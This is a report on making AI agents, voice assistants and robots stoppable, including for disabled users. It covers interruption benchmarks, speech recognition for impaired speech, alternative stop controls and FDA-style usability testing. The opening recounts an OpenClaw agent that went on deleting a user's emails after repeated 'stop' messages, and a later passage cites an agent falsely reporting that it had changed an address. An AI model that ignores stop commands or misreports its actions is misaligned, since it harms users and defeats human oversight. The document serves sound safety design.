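At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its notes read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.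 The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but it could lose that promise in the same way it lost the original instruction.

Sources differ on how much damage the agent did. Dataconomy reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, refers to hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The story rests mainly on Yue's own posts and screenshots, which are good evidence that her messages failed to stop the agent but weaker evidence of why.

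Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but not why three clear commands to stop had no effect. The agent may have started a command that repeated by itself, and the model might not have read new messages until that command ended. Or the model may have read the messages and not acted on them. In either case, Yue's only stop control on the phone was a request to the malfunctioning agent.

A better control would send the stop command to the program that runs the agent, because that program can end the agent's processes without going through the model. Users also need a way to revoke the agent's email access from another device in case the agent's computer doesn't respond. Yue was close enough to run to the machine, but a wheelchair user on another floor, or anyone away from home, could not have reached it in time to stop the deletions.

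### How well voice models respond to interruption

Most recent tests of interruption measure whether a voice model stops talking. They concentrate on "full-duplex" models, which listen while they speak.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models with live interruptions. A simulated user listened to the model's speech and chose a moment to play a recorded interruption. The researchers measured how often the model fell silent and how long it took. They also tested whether the model kept talking when it should, such as when a listener only murmured agreement.

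| Model | Fell silent when interrupted | Delay | Kept talking when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98.0% | 0.96 s | 46.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 s | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 s | 70.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 94.7% | 1.80 s | 82.4% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 s | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 s | 72.5% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 98.8% | 3.05 s | 82.9% |
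| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98.2% | 3.47 s | 85.8% |
| FLM-Audio | 97.3% | 4.13 s | 75.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 95.1% | 5.20 s | 91.9% |

The success rates are high, and the four commercial models (GPT-Realtime, Gemini, Grok and Qwen) never failed. The delays vary much more. Models that stopped sooner also tended to stop when they shouldn't have, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the last two columns. Ten models are too few to prove a general rule, but the pattern fits the usual trade-off between missed and false activations. Moshi was the quickest to stop, but in about three out of ten successful stops it began talking again before the user had finished.

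Different tests can give very different results for the same model. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven systems with unrelated requests, up to 30 times each. Moshi gave way 57% of the time, compared with 98% in the other test. GPT-Live and Gemini Live always gave way, and GPT-Realtime did 97% of the time. But when the user just said "ok" or "mhm", GPT-Realtime lost the thread of its answer in half the trials, compared with one of 30 for GPT-Live.

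He and colleagues also tested a conventional system that turns speech into text, writes an answer and reads it aloud. It does not listen while it speaks, and it responded to only 23% of interruptions. Someone using a system like this needs a button to stop it, even if they speak clearly.

Some tests set a deadline, such as the two seconds *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) allows for the model to fall silent. Judging by their delays in the table, Grok Voice and Qwen would often miss that deadline, though they always stopped eventually.

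*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-second limit in 278 customer-service tasks with simulated callers. Its responsiveness score combined how often the agent replied to the caller with how often it stopped talking when interrupted. OpenAI's model scored 100%, xAI's 83% and Google's 69%. But OpenAI's model correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people, compared with 57% for xAI's and 54% for Google's. The OpenAI and Google models were earlier versions than those in the table above.

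Few of these tests show whether an interruption stops an action. *EchoChain* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks focused on the timing of interruptions, not on whether the model used what the person had said. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with recordings of real people who abandon a request or correct themselves while asking an agent to use a tool. However, its simulated tools respond instantly, so no purchase is ever in progress when the user interrupts.

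### Whose speech the software gets wrong

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Dysarthria, a group of disorders that affect control of the speech muscles, sharply raises this rate. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites studies in which the rate often exceeds 30% for people with moderate impairment and 60% for those with severe impairment.

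The Speech Accessibility Project has collected far more recordings than earlier researchers had. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or stroke. The comparison system was Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, with no extra training on disabled speakers.

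| Speakers | Whisper without extra training | Systems trained on the project's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| All speakers in the final test | 17.8% | 8.1% (best team) |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 17.1% | 10.1% (average of the top five) |
| People with ALS | 16.9% | 7.4% (average of the top five) |

Extra training more than halved the errors, even for people whose speech was not in the training data. This is strong evidence that much of the problem is in the software and its training, so developers can reduce it. But between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell fivefold for people without dysarthria and only threefold for people with it.

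Averages hide large differences between individuals. With untrained Whisper, the average error rate per speaker with Parkinson's was 18.5%, but the standard deviation was 19.3 percentage points, so some people had far more errors than the average. The final test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for separate results.

A newer speech recogniser can be less accurate than the one it replaces. Version 3 of the large Whisper model made errors in 22.8% of words in the final test, five percentage points more than version 2. A software update could therefore make a spoken stop less reliable for someone who has used it successfully for months.

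A word error rate does not directly predict how often a system will miss "stop". The word is short and has no surrounding words to help the recogniser, but the system may need to choose from only a few commands. Zheng and colleagues give the example of two systems that made errors on "how do you spell exercise". One transcribed it as "how do you feel exercise" and the other as "how to spell exercise". The first made fewer errors but lost the meaning. Similarly, an agent that recognised every word except "stop" would have a low word error rate.

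For other groups, the evidence is thinner:

- People who stutter. Seven speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project's data had very long runs of stuttering, but Zheng and colleagues give no separate error rate for them. They found that untrained Whisper tends to leave out disfluent speech, which might include a broken-up "st-st-stop". CANAXESS's *Accessible voice UX*, a guide from an accessibility consultancy, notes that dysfluency can increase under pressure.
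- People with quiet voices. Parkinson's often makes the voice weak, breathy or even whispered, so the speech detector may reject it before the recogniser hears it. Old age can weaken the voice as well, but the project's results are not broken down by age.
- People with accents. Ray and colleagues gave their simulated callers a range of accents. The share of shopping tasks that xAI's agent completed fell from 48% to 30%. OpenAI's fell from 71% to 60%, and Google's from 45% to 44%. The voices were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide.
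- People who are shouting. He and colleagues played five shouted and five whispered requests to each system. GPT-Live gave a suitable reply to nine of the ten, Gemini Live to seven and GPT-Realtime to five. These voices were synthetic too.

None of these tests gives an error rate for crying or breathless speech, which matter most for an emergency control. A designer should not assume that they resemble calm speech, because sobs break up words and a person gasping for air may get out only part of a word.

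Some people cannot stop a voice agent by speaking, including people who are mute, some deaf people, people whose breathing tube prevents speech and anyone who is choking. Aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, can prevent a person from finding the word even though their voice works. Others can speak but are afraid to, such as someone hiding from a violent partner.

### A fixed stop word or the model's judgement

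A developer can detect the stop command with a small program that listens for one word, or use the language model to interpret what the user says. Chen's prototype uses a small program on the phone to detect its wake word, "Richard", and could detect a stop word the same way. This method would need no internet connection and would still work if the main model was stuck.

The stop word must work without the wake word. In Chen's prototype, a user who says the wake word, "Richard", has to wait for a greeting before making a request. The wait is acceptable for checking the weather, but someone trying to stop a payment would lose time and might forget the wake word.

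A small program that listens only for "stop" will miss "no, wait", "not that one" and "hang on". It may also react to "don't stop", to a question about a bus stop or to a character shouting "stop" on television. The agent itself can trigger the program by saying the word while reading a story aloud.

A language model can handle far more ways of saying the same thing, but it takes longer and may misinterpret them. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from interruptions, includes the example "Actually wait, use my work email instead". "Actually wait" sounds like a stop command, but the user wants the task to continue with a different address. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on additions, revisions and retractions in the middle of a task, any of which could begin with "No, wait".

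The system can pause on the first "wait", before it knows what the user means, then listen to the rest and continue, change the task or cancel it. If it's still unsure, it stays paused. The small program and the language model can run at the same time, and either can impose a pause that the other can't overrule.

Both methods have difficulty with speech from other people and from televisions. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent broke off and replied, "Sure, take your time." *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a benchmark, Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, with separate tests for background speech and for a third person talking to the user. A system could learn to respond only to its owner's voice, but it would then ignore a visitor who saw the danger first, and it might fail to recognize the owner's voice if stress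 changed it.

Raising the detection threshold keeps out more such sounds, but it also makes the detector miss more real commands, especially slurred ones. As an invented example, suppose a detector scores each sound by how closely it resembles "stop". A typical speaker's "stop" scores 80 on average, a slurred one 60 and similar sounds from the television 30. The scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10, 15 and 10 respectively.

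| Setting | Typical speaker's stops missed | Slurred stops missed | False stops per 100 television sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 65 | 6.7% | 63% | 0.02 |
| Threshold of 45 | 0.02% | 16% | 6.7 |
| Threshold of 60, after training on the user's slurred speech | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.13 |

The threshold of 65 would look good in an ordinary trial. If 5% of the participants had slurred speech, the agent would miss 9.5% of stops overall, and a developer might never notice that it missed most of the stops from that group. Lowering the threshold helps that group but lets the television stop the agent several times a day. The last row assumes that training raises the user's average score to 75 and narrows the spread to 10. This balances missed and false stops much better than moving the threshold alone.

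Training also lets people choose their own signal. Someone who can't pronounce "stop" may be able to make the same vowel sound each time. A stop triggered by that sound would be more selective than the one on the old DeVAR robot, which responded to any loud noise. The user would need to record the sound in several conditions, including when tired, and keep a second control for when their voice fails.

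### Adding up the delays

In the Japanese experiment with a robot pendant, people took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. This figure allows a rough estimate of how much longer speech takes than a hardware button, assuming that a person could start saying "stop" just as quickly.

| Step | Spoken stop | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing, deciding and acting | 0.53 s | 0.53 s |
| System response | 1.61 to 2.41 s | 0.02 s |
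| Total | 2.14 to 2.94 s | 0.55 s |

The response times for speech come from the four commercial models that Dong and colleagues tested. The figure for the button comes from the feeding robot whose software checks its stop button 60 times a second, so a press waits at most about 0.02 seconds for the next check. A voice agent's button would need an equally direct connection to the software that carries out the agent's actions.

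Pressing the button stops the agent about 1.6 to 2.4 seconds sooner than speaking does. At 150 words a minute, an agent can say four to six more words in that time, enough to tell a salesperson "yes, please go ahead". But speaking is quicker for a user who needs an extra three seconds to reach the button, provided that the system understands them. A spoken stop may therefore be the best first choice for someone who speaks clearly but moves their hands slowly.

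Having to repeat a command soon cancels this advantage. If the system misses the first "stop" and the user waits two seconds before trying again, the total time rises to at least four seconds. If the system misses the word because of how the person speaks, a second attempt may fail for the same reason.

Part of the delay comes from sending sound to a distant server and back. He et al. measured about 1.5 seconds of network and buffering delay for GPT-Live, some of it due to their own connection. Detecting a stop word on the user's device would avoid the round trip.

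Even the button's 0.55 seconds covers only the time until the system registers the stop command. If the button only silences the agent, a 30-second command the agent is already running, like the one in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, could still run to the end.

### Buttons, switches, text and hanging up

No single alternative to speech suits everyone, so a voice agent needs at least one stop control that uses neither speech nor the language model.

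| Route | Who it may suit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware button | Blind users and people with unclear speech | It is in another room |
| Tap anywhere on the screen | People with poor aim | The phone is locked, or a screen reader intercepts the tap |
| Accessibility switch | People who cannot use their hands or voice | The switch is busy with another task |
| Phone keypad | Blind callers and people on an old phone | The user has to take the phone from their ear |
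| Typed "stop" | Deaf users and people who must stay quiet | The message goes to the model and waits its turn |
| Hanging up | Almost anyone on a call | The agent keeps working |

Hanging up is the most misleading of these because it feels final but may not stop the agent's work. Chen's prototype deliberately continues a task after the user leaves, and has separate controls for ending the conversation, muting the agent and cancelling the work. In one trial, a script gave the agent a programming task and closed the connection, and the agent kept working until an outside service failed. This is convenient for someone who wants to leave a long task running, but someone who hangs up in alarm probably wants everything to stop.

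The three controls make sense, but a frightened user shouldn't have to choose among them. A single emergency control can silence the agent and pause all its tasks, and the user can decide later which to resume. If a user hangs up while a payment is waiting for approval, the safest default is to cancel it. Chen also warns that cancelling a task doesn't undo changes the agent has already made outside the system.

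OpenAI's guide describes another option, push-to-talk, in which the user holds down a key to speak. The app turns off automatic speech detection, so a cough or a television can't interrupt the agent. Pressing the key also cancels any response in progress, which gives people with unclear speech a reliable way to silence the agent. Holding the key may be hard for someone with weak hands, so the app should also let them press once to start talking and again to finish.

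Yue's messages show that typed commands need a separate path. The software can check each message for words such as "stop" or "cancel" before passing it to the model and, if it finds one, pause the agent immediately. People who type slowly need a single large key for this. People who speak through a communication device could store "stop" on one key, but the device should send the command directly instead of saying it into a microphone.

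CANAXESS recommends letting people switch between speech, typing and touch during a task, and says that recovering from an error should not depend on more speech. If the system still can't reliably interpret something a user has said twice, asking a third time is unlikely to help. The agent should pause, and the screen should show a large "stop" button.

### Telling deaf and blind users what has stopped

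A deaf user can't hear an agent fall silent, which a hearing user may take as proof that it has stopped. If the agent is phoning a restaurant for them, deaf users need live captions and a visible sign that the call has ended. A vibration can draw their attention to the screen, but it should differ from the one for an ordinary message.

Blind users may hear the agent stop but not know what happened to the order. In *Can a Blind User Stop Your AI Agent?*, Bartak (2026) argues that nobody can control an agent through a button whose effect they can't inspect, and that screen-reader users can't inspect an effect that appears only on the screen. Bartak proposes testing spoken status messages but has not run the test. The argument holds without it, because a blind person won't know that a button has turned grey or a red banner has appeared unless the screen reader announces it.

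Screen readers also create a problem because the agent's microphone may pick up their speech. Software that removes only the agent's own voice could treat this speech as the user's. When the screen reader announces that a task has stopped, it might then start a new exchange. Headphones would prevent this, but the app should also ignore the screen reader's voice where the phone allows it.

The wording of the confirmation matters for everyone. The Model Context Protocol advises apps to show when a user has requested a cancellation. A request is not yet a result, so the app needs at least four different messages:

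- "Stopping the order." The system has registered the command but does not know the result.
- "Order stopped. You have not paid." The shop has confirmed the cancellation.
- "Too late to stop. You have paid £40." The message should also say how to get a refund.
- "I can't tell whether the order went through." The user may need to check with the shop or the bank.

These messages should come from the shop's or bank's records, not from the language model's account of what it did. In one of Ray and colleagues' tests, an agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" when it had changed nothing. An agent could also falsely announce that it had cancelled an order.

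Deafblind users also need all four messages, through a braille display or vibration patterns they have learned. Two short buzzes for "stopped" and a long buzz for "not stopped" may be easier to tell apart under stress than several similar patterns. If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, the device should signal that too, so the user knows to try another way to stop the agent.

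## Testing a stop control under stress and with disabled users

A frightened user may fail to stop a machine even when the stop control is within reach, wired straight to the motors and easy to press. To find out whether people can stop it, a team has to put them in something like an emergency and watch what they do. Researchers have rarely done this with robots or voice agents, but they have often done it with medical devices that ordinary people have to use in a crisis.

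### How often people fail with medical emergency devices

An adrenaline injector treats anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill. In *Patients' ability to treat anaphylaxis using adrenaline autoinjectors*, Umasunthar, Procktor and colleagues (2015) trained mothers of children with food allergies to use one of two injectors. Each mother had to show she could use it before she left. Six weeks later, the researchers tested the mothers in a simulated emergency. After a year, they gave many of the mothers a model they had never been trained on, which for some was one that speaks its instructions aloud.

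Other studies tested people without any such preparation. In *Accuracy in use of adrenalin auto-injectors in a simulated emergency situation* (Knibb and Morton, 2015), 90 adults tried to inject an actor pretending to be unconscious while an ambulance siren played. In *Severe anaphylactic reaction to contrast agent* (Pape, Meissnitzer and colleagues, 2025), 95 hospital doctors watched a video of a patient having a reaction, then received a practice injector.

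Two teams ran tests with defibrillators, which give an electric shock to restore a normal heartbeat. Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004), in *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, asked 64 people to rush into a room and save a manikin with one of four defibrillator models. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students who had just started their course.

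| Study | People and device | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Umasunthar and colleagues | Mothers, six weeks after training | 58% |
| Umasunthar and colleagues | Mothers, unfamiliar injector with spoken instructions | 7% |
| Umasunthar and colleagues | Mothers, other unfamiliar injectors | 51% |
| Knibb and Morton | Untrained adults without instructions, EpiPen or JEXT injector | 100% |
| Knibb and Morton | Untrained adults without instructions, Emerade injector | 18% |
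| Pape and colleagues | Doctors, EpiPen trainer | 68% |
| Andre and colleagues | Untrained adults, four defibrillators | 0% to 56%, depending on the model |
| Beckers and colleagues | New medical students, one defibrillator | 4% |

Overall, the mothers did about as well with an unfamiliar injector as with the one they had trained on, and far better with the talking injector. Medical knowledge did not make up for a confusing design, and 30 of the 95 doctors would have injected their own thumb.

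Andre and colleagues' ranking warrants a little caution because Philips paid for the study, employed three of its authors and makes one of the two best models, although a competitor makes the other.

Using an injector takes four steps, so a stop control that needs only one movement should have a lower error rate, though the studies can't show how much lower. They also largely leave out disabled users. Andre and colleagues excluded people with uncorrected sight or hearing loss, and anyone who could not kneel or hold a package. The spoken instructions that helped the mothers would not help a deaf parent, and Yee, Kern and colleagues (2024) point to the same barrier in defibrillators in *Perceptions of Automatic External Defibrillator Use and Accessibility*.

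### The test in eight steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should test them with users. The guidance isn't binding. FDA revised it in August 2026, but its expectations for this kind of test have not changed, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the method also suits machines that have nothing to do with medicine. Adapted to a stop control, it goes as follows:

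1. State the critical task and its time limit. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm.
2. Recruit each user group separately, with at least 15 people in each.
3. Decide what to tell participants about the machine and the test.
4. Create stress, and check that participants felt it.
5. Spring the emergency without warning. A researcher holds a second stop control in case the participant can't stop the machine.
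6. Measure what happens, from the start of the danger until the person knows that the machine has stopped.
7. Analyse every failure to find its cause, and judge each group by itself.
8. Fix the design and test it again, with people who have not met the emergency before.

For a robot, the time limit is the distance to the person minus the robot's stopping distance, all divided by its speed. For a voice agent, the limit might be the time between announcing an order and placing it. The team should set the limit before the first participant arrives, or it will be tempted to relax the limit when one group is slow.

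### Choosing the user groups

The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if their characteristics are likely to affect how they use the device, or if they do different tasks with it. For a stop control, testers could sensibly group people by the step their impairment blocks. That might give separate groups for people who can't see the control, hear a warning, reach the control, press it, speak clearly, or follow what is happening. Carers would be a seventh group. Some participants in each group should have more than one impairment, because many users do.

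FDA also wants the test to include people with functional limitations if those limitations are common among the patients who need the device. Its example is diabetes, which can damage eyesight and the sense of touch. But a manufacturer may choose not to design for these people, as long as the label explains which abilities a user needs. Labeling is a poor solution for a driverless taxi because a passenger may never see the label.

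Nearly half of the user studies of physically assistive robots involved no participants with the target disabilities, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2024). Their absence may not matter much for some research questions, but it matters a great deal for a stop control, because a disability can prevent someone from using the control at all.

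The company's own staff should not take part. They know where the button is, and they may want the product to pass.

### What participants should know beforehand

Participants should get the same training as real users, if any. They also need time to forget some of it. The FDA suggests waiting at least an hour between training and testing, and a day or more if forgetting is one of the risks. The manual can be available if real users would have it at hand, but nobody should tell participants to read it.

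Early in the design, researchers often ask people to think aloud as they use a device. The FDA doesn't accept this in the final test because people don't behave that way in real use. Thinking aloud would also spoil a test of a voice agent, since the participant's commentary could interrupt the agent.

Deciding what to tell participants about the emergency itself is harder. In Collins's pendant experiment, the men knew that the robot often malfunctioned, so they were waiting for it to happen. Saying nothing would make a better test but would deny people the chance to refuse. A fair compromise is to tell everyone that the machine may do something unexpected, that it cannot injure them and that they can leave at any time, without saying what will happen or when. The researchers explain everything afterwards.

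Participants are promised that nobody can be hurt, and that has to be true. A feeding robot could carry a foam spoon and drift towards the user's shoulder instead of stopping at the mouth. A driverless vehicle could be simulated, or it could be a real car on a closed track with a safety driver. A voice agent could start to buy the wrong thing from an imitation shop. Participants have to believe that something has gone wrong, which is difficult when they know they are safe. People in Robinette and colleagues' mock fire also doubted that the emergency was real.

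### Ways to create stress

The table compares five common methods. Its entries are based on general knowledge of the methods and impairments, not on trials with stop controls.

| Method | What it mainly raises | How to check | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure, such as a visible countdown | Hurry and mistakes | More errors than in a calm session | It can humiliate people who can only move slowly |
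| Noise, such as a siren | Startle and distraction | A jump in heart rate | Deaf people may not notice it, and it can set off spasms or bad memories |
| A second task, such as counting backwards | Mental load more than fear | The person gets worse at the second task | It may occupy the only way the person can communicate |
| A surprise event in a simulator or virtual reality | Startle and fear | Heart rate, sweating and the person's own rating | Nausea, and a headset that hides the real control or does not fit |
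| A standard laboratory stressor | Stress before the emergency begins | Hormones in saliva, or blood pressure | The stress has nothing to do with the machine |

Researchers widely use two methods to induce stress in the laboratory. In the Trier Social Stress Test, people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unsmiling panel. In the cold pressor test, they hold a hand in ice water for up to a few minutes. Both are useful for comparing two buttons under the same conditions, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a control is good enough, because a person who has just given a speech to strangers is not in the same state as one whose robot has lunged at them.

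For that decision, the main source of stress should be the surprise, along with whatever would be happening around the machine in real life. The FDA mentions dim light, simultaneous alarms, distractions and multitasking. Knibb and Morton staged a stressful scene at little cost, using a siren and an actor. Their participants skimmed the written instructions and missed important parts.

A staged emergency may not frighten the participants. Umasunthar and colleagues took saliva samples from mothers before and after the simulated emergency at one year. Amylase, an enzyme that rises quickly when the body reacts to a threat, went up, but cortisol, a hormone in a slower stress response, did not. The mothers were probably stressed, but perhaps not deeply. A comparison group who handled an injector calmly would have shown how much of the rise in amylase came from the emergency.

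Measuring fear through heart rate, sweat or saliva works less well for some disabled people. A spinal cord injury can weaken the heart's response to fear and prevent sweating below the injury. Someone with severe tremor may have a raised heart rate just from the effort of moving. A cotton swab used to collect saliva may be a choking hazard for a person who has trouble swallowing. Asking people how frightened they were, in a form they can answer, is crude but works for most of them.

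### Ethical limits

Some of the people who most need a stop control should not be badly frightened. A sudden shock or ice water, which raises blood pressure, can be dangerous for someone with heart disease. In many people with quadriplegia, pain or cold below the level of the injury can trigger autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden and sometimes life-threatening rise in blood pressure. Smoke, screams or a siren may bring back a trauma.

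If a test excludes everyone who might be harmed by the stress, nobody will know whether the control works for them. They can instead take part in a milder version, in which the machine still does something unexpected but without alarms or physical threats. A doctor or therapist who knows the person can help decide what is safe. The results should state how many people had the milder version, because it may make the control look better than it is.

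Some participants will still become distressed, so the protocol needs a rule for how to respond. Umasunthar and colleagues did not invite mothers to the second part of their trial if the first had clearly distressed them. A participant who can't speak needs an agreed signal for leaving the test, and it must differ from the stop command being tested.

Frightening each person once is easier to justify than doing it repeatedly, and it also gives the most useful result. Grice and colleagues asked people to act out a wince partly because of ethical concerns about repeatedly provoking real fear.

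### Why the first surprise matters most

In a real emergency, most people will be using the stop control in earnest for the first time. A test can reproduce that first use only once per person. FDA therefore recommends a single test session for home defibrillators, because a person's performance on a later attempt would be irrelevant.

On their first attempt, Beckers and colleagues' students took 81 seconds on average to give a shock, and the slowest took 178. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture that did not cover the particular device, the average was 57 seconds and the slowest took 95. The study can't separate the effect of the lecture from that of the first attempt. Reporting only the second result would have made the device look much faster than it is for a first-time user.

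The main result of a stop-control test should be the share of people who stop the machine in time on the first, unannounced trial. Later trials can test other things, such as whether a sensor reliably detects the same movement.

"First" here means the user's first emergency, which may come long after they first use the machine. A passenger in a driverless taxi may need the stop control on their first ride. Someone with a feeding robot is more likely to need it after weeks of uneventful meals, when they no longer expect trouble. The test for that user should include several ordinary sessions, with the emergency in one of the later ones.

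### What to measure

The team should record at least five things.

- Success within the time limit. The definition must describe a real stop, not just a press. Andre and colleagues counted three people as successful who had left the plastic liner on a defibrillator pad, because the device still gave a shock command, although the shock would have been much weaker. The equivalent for a voice agent is silence while the order goes through.
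- The slowest times. People who never stop the machine belong in this count too. Pape and colleagues give a median of 18 seconds, but only for the 30 doctors who used the injector correctly. Since 65 of the 95 failed, the typical doctor never got there.
- Presses on the wrong control. Three of Beckers and colleagues' students tried to press the shock button on a model that gives the shock by itself, and switched the device off. This was on their second attempt, after the lecture.
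- False activations, which the team has to count during ordinary use and not just in the emergency.
- Whether the person knew that the machine had stopped. A neutral question is best, such as "What is the robot doing now?" Asking "Did you notice that it stopped?" gives the answer away.

After the lecture, students took about a minute on average to give a shock. The slowest took 95 seconds, and three switched the defibrillator off and gave no shock. An average can hide such results, and Beckers and colleagues wrongly concluded that everyone had given a shock in under a minute.

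A test team can choose a remedy more easily if it counts failed attempts to use the stop control separately from cases where nobody tried. A bigger or closer button may help people who tried and failed, but people who never tried may need a clearer warning or an automatic stop.

Recording the tests on video makes the scoring easier to check. Umasunthar and colleagues had an allergist from outside the research team score their recordings, and the scores closely matched those of the researchers in the room.

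Participants' accounts of their own performance help explain failures but shouldn't be used to count successes. The mothers rated their confidence at about 7.5 out of 10 at six weeks, when most of them had just failed. FDA recommends interviewing participants after the test, with open questions about each mistake and each close call, where someone nearly failed but recovered. Participants often explain exactly what confused them. Interviews with people who sign or use a communication device will take longer, so the schedule has to include extra time.

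### A pass in every group

Suppose 60 people test a stop control, 15 from each of four groups. All the blind, deaf and wheelchair-using participants stop the machine in time, but only 9 of the 15 people with a tremor do. The overall success rate is 90%, even though the control fails for 40% of those with a tremor.

The control should therefore have to pass in every group separately. If a machine has a button, a wearable switch and a spoken command, no single one has to suit everyone. A participant passes by stopping the machine in time with any of them, provided that the same choice would be available in real life.

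According to slides from the National Academies, FDA does not accept a target such as "90% of first-time users will succeed" as proof that a medical device is safe, and manufacturers had used such targets to avoid explaining the failures. FDA instead expects manufacturers to investigate each failure that could cause serious harm, and to show either that they have removed the cause or that they can't practicably reduce the risk further.

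This is also a good rule for stop controls. One failure in a group of 15 may be bad luck or the first sign of a fault that affects hundreds of users. Testers can often tell which from the video and the interview, but not from the number alone.

The FDA lets manufacturers set aside an error if the test conditions caused it, but warns that having many such explanations suggests the test was unrealistic. When a participant doesn't press a stop control, testers will be tempted to say the person "would have pressed it if the danger had been real". Not pressing it should still count as a failure unless something specific about the test held the person back.

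### How many people to test

FDA's figure of 15 people per group comes largely from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Faulkner then drew many random groups from those 60 users. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and always at least 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average, but only 55% in the worst case.

Those people were using software at a computer, and most of its problems were probably more common than the rare failures that matter in an emergency. The FDA says no simple formula gives the right size for a test, but two calculations show what a test of a given size can and cannot reveal.

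The first gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once:

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − share of users affected)^(number of people)

If a fault affects one user in ten, a test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing it. Each participant has a 90% chance of not encountering the fault, so the chance that all 15 miss it is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. If the fault affects one user in twenty, the chance of revealing it drops to 54%.

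The second calculation starts from a perfect result and asks how bad the control could still be:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of people)

If 15 people test a stop control with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At any higher rate, all 15 people would succeed less than 5% of the time.

| People tested, all successful | The true failure rate could still be | Chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in ten |
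|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 8 | 31% | 57% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

Fifteen people per group is a reasonable number for finding problems with a control, but too few to show that the control is reliable. In Andre and colleagues' study, the two best defibrillators each succeeded in all 14 of their valid trials, but either could still have a failure rate of up to 19%.

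To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 5%, a team needs to test 59 people with no failures, or 93 with one failure. Testing 59 people in each of seven user groups would require 413 people, which is more than most companies can manage, and some groups may not have 59 volunteers.

Even a good control can easily miss this standard. If its true failure rate is 2%, there is only a 30% chance that 59 people in a row will succeed. After a failure, the team should investigate and test more people rather than conclude that the control is bad.

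Testing 59 people also gives a 95% chance that the slowest of them takes longer to use the stop control than 95% of all users. With 15 people the chance is only 54%, so a team that tests 15 should allow some margin beyond the slowest time it records when it sets the machine's speed.

Testing for false activations depends more on hours of use than on the number of people. If a trial has no false activations, the true hourly rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of hours. Thirty hours of meals without a false stop could still mean one every ten hours, or about one a week for someone who spends an hour and a half a day eating.

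### Testing the same person several times

Testing 60 people once each tells the team much more than having 15 people stop the machine four times each, though both give 60 results. After the first trial, participants are no longer surprised. Someone who can't reach the button will also fail all four times, and the last three failures add nothing new.

A common correction uses r, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how alike one person's results are:

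equivalent number of people = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 60 trials give about as much information as one trial each from 24 people. If each person either always succeeds or always fails, r is 1 and the trials give only as much as one each from 15 people. For disabled users r may well be high, because a control often either suits a person's body or doesn't.

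Repeated trials are more useful when the question is about one individual. Two people with cerebral palsy may have less in common than either has with someone who has had a stroke, so an average for people with cerebral palsy may not describe any of them. When a therapist fits a switch to one person, the relevant failure rate is that person's own, and twenty successful stops in a row would put it below about 14%. The trials should cover mornings and evenings, good days and bad ones, and every position in which the person uses the robot, because twenty presses in ten minutes show only that the switch worked that afternoon.

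### Reaching small groups

Some groups, such as people who can move only their eyes, are so small or scattered that 15 participants would be hard to find. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, advises saving some hard-to-recruit participants for later rounds instead of using them all at the start.

A test emergency fully surprises each participant only the first time, so the team can save it for a design it believes is finished. In earlier sessions without an emergency, participants can help choose a switch's position and the force needed to operate it. These early rounds need only about five to eight people from each group.

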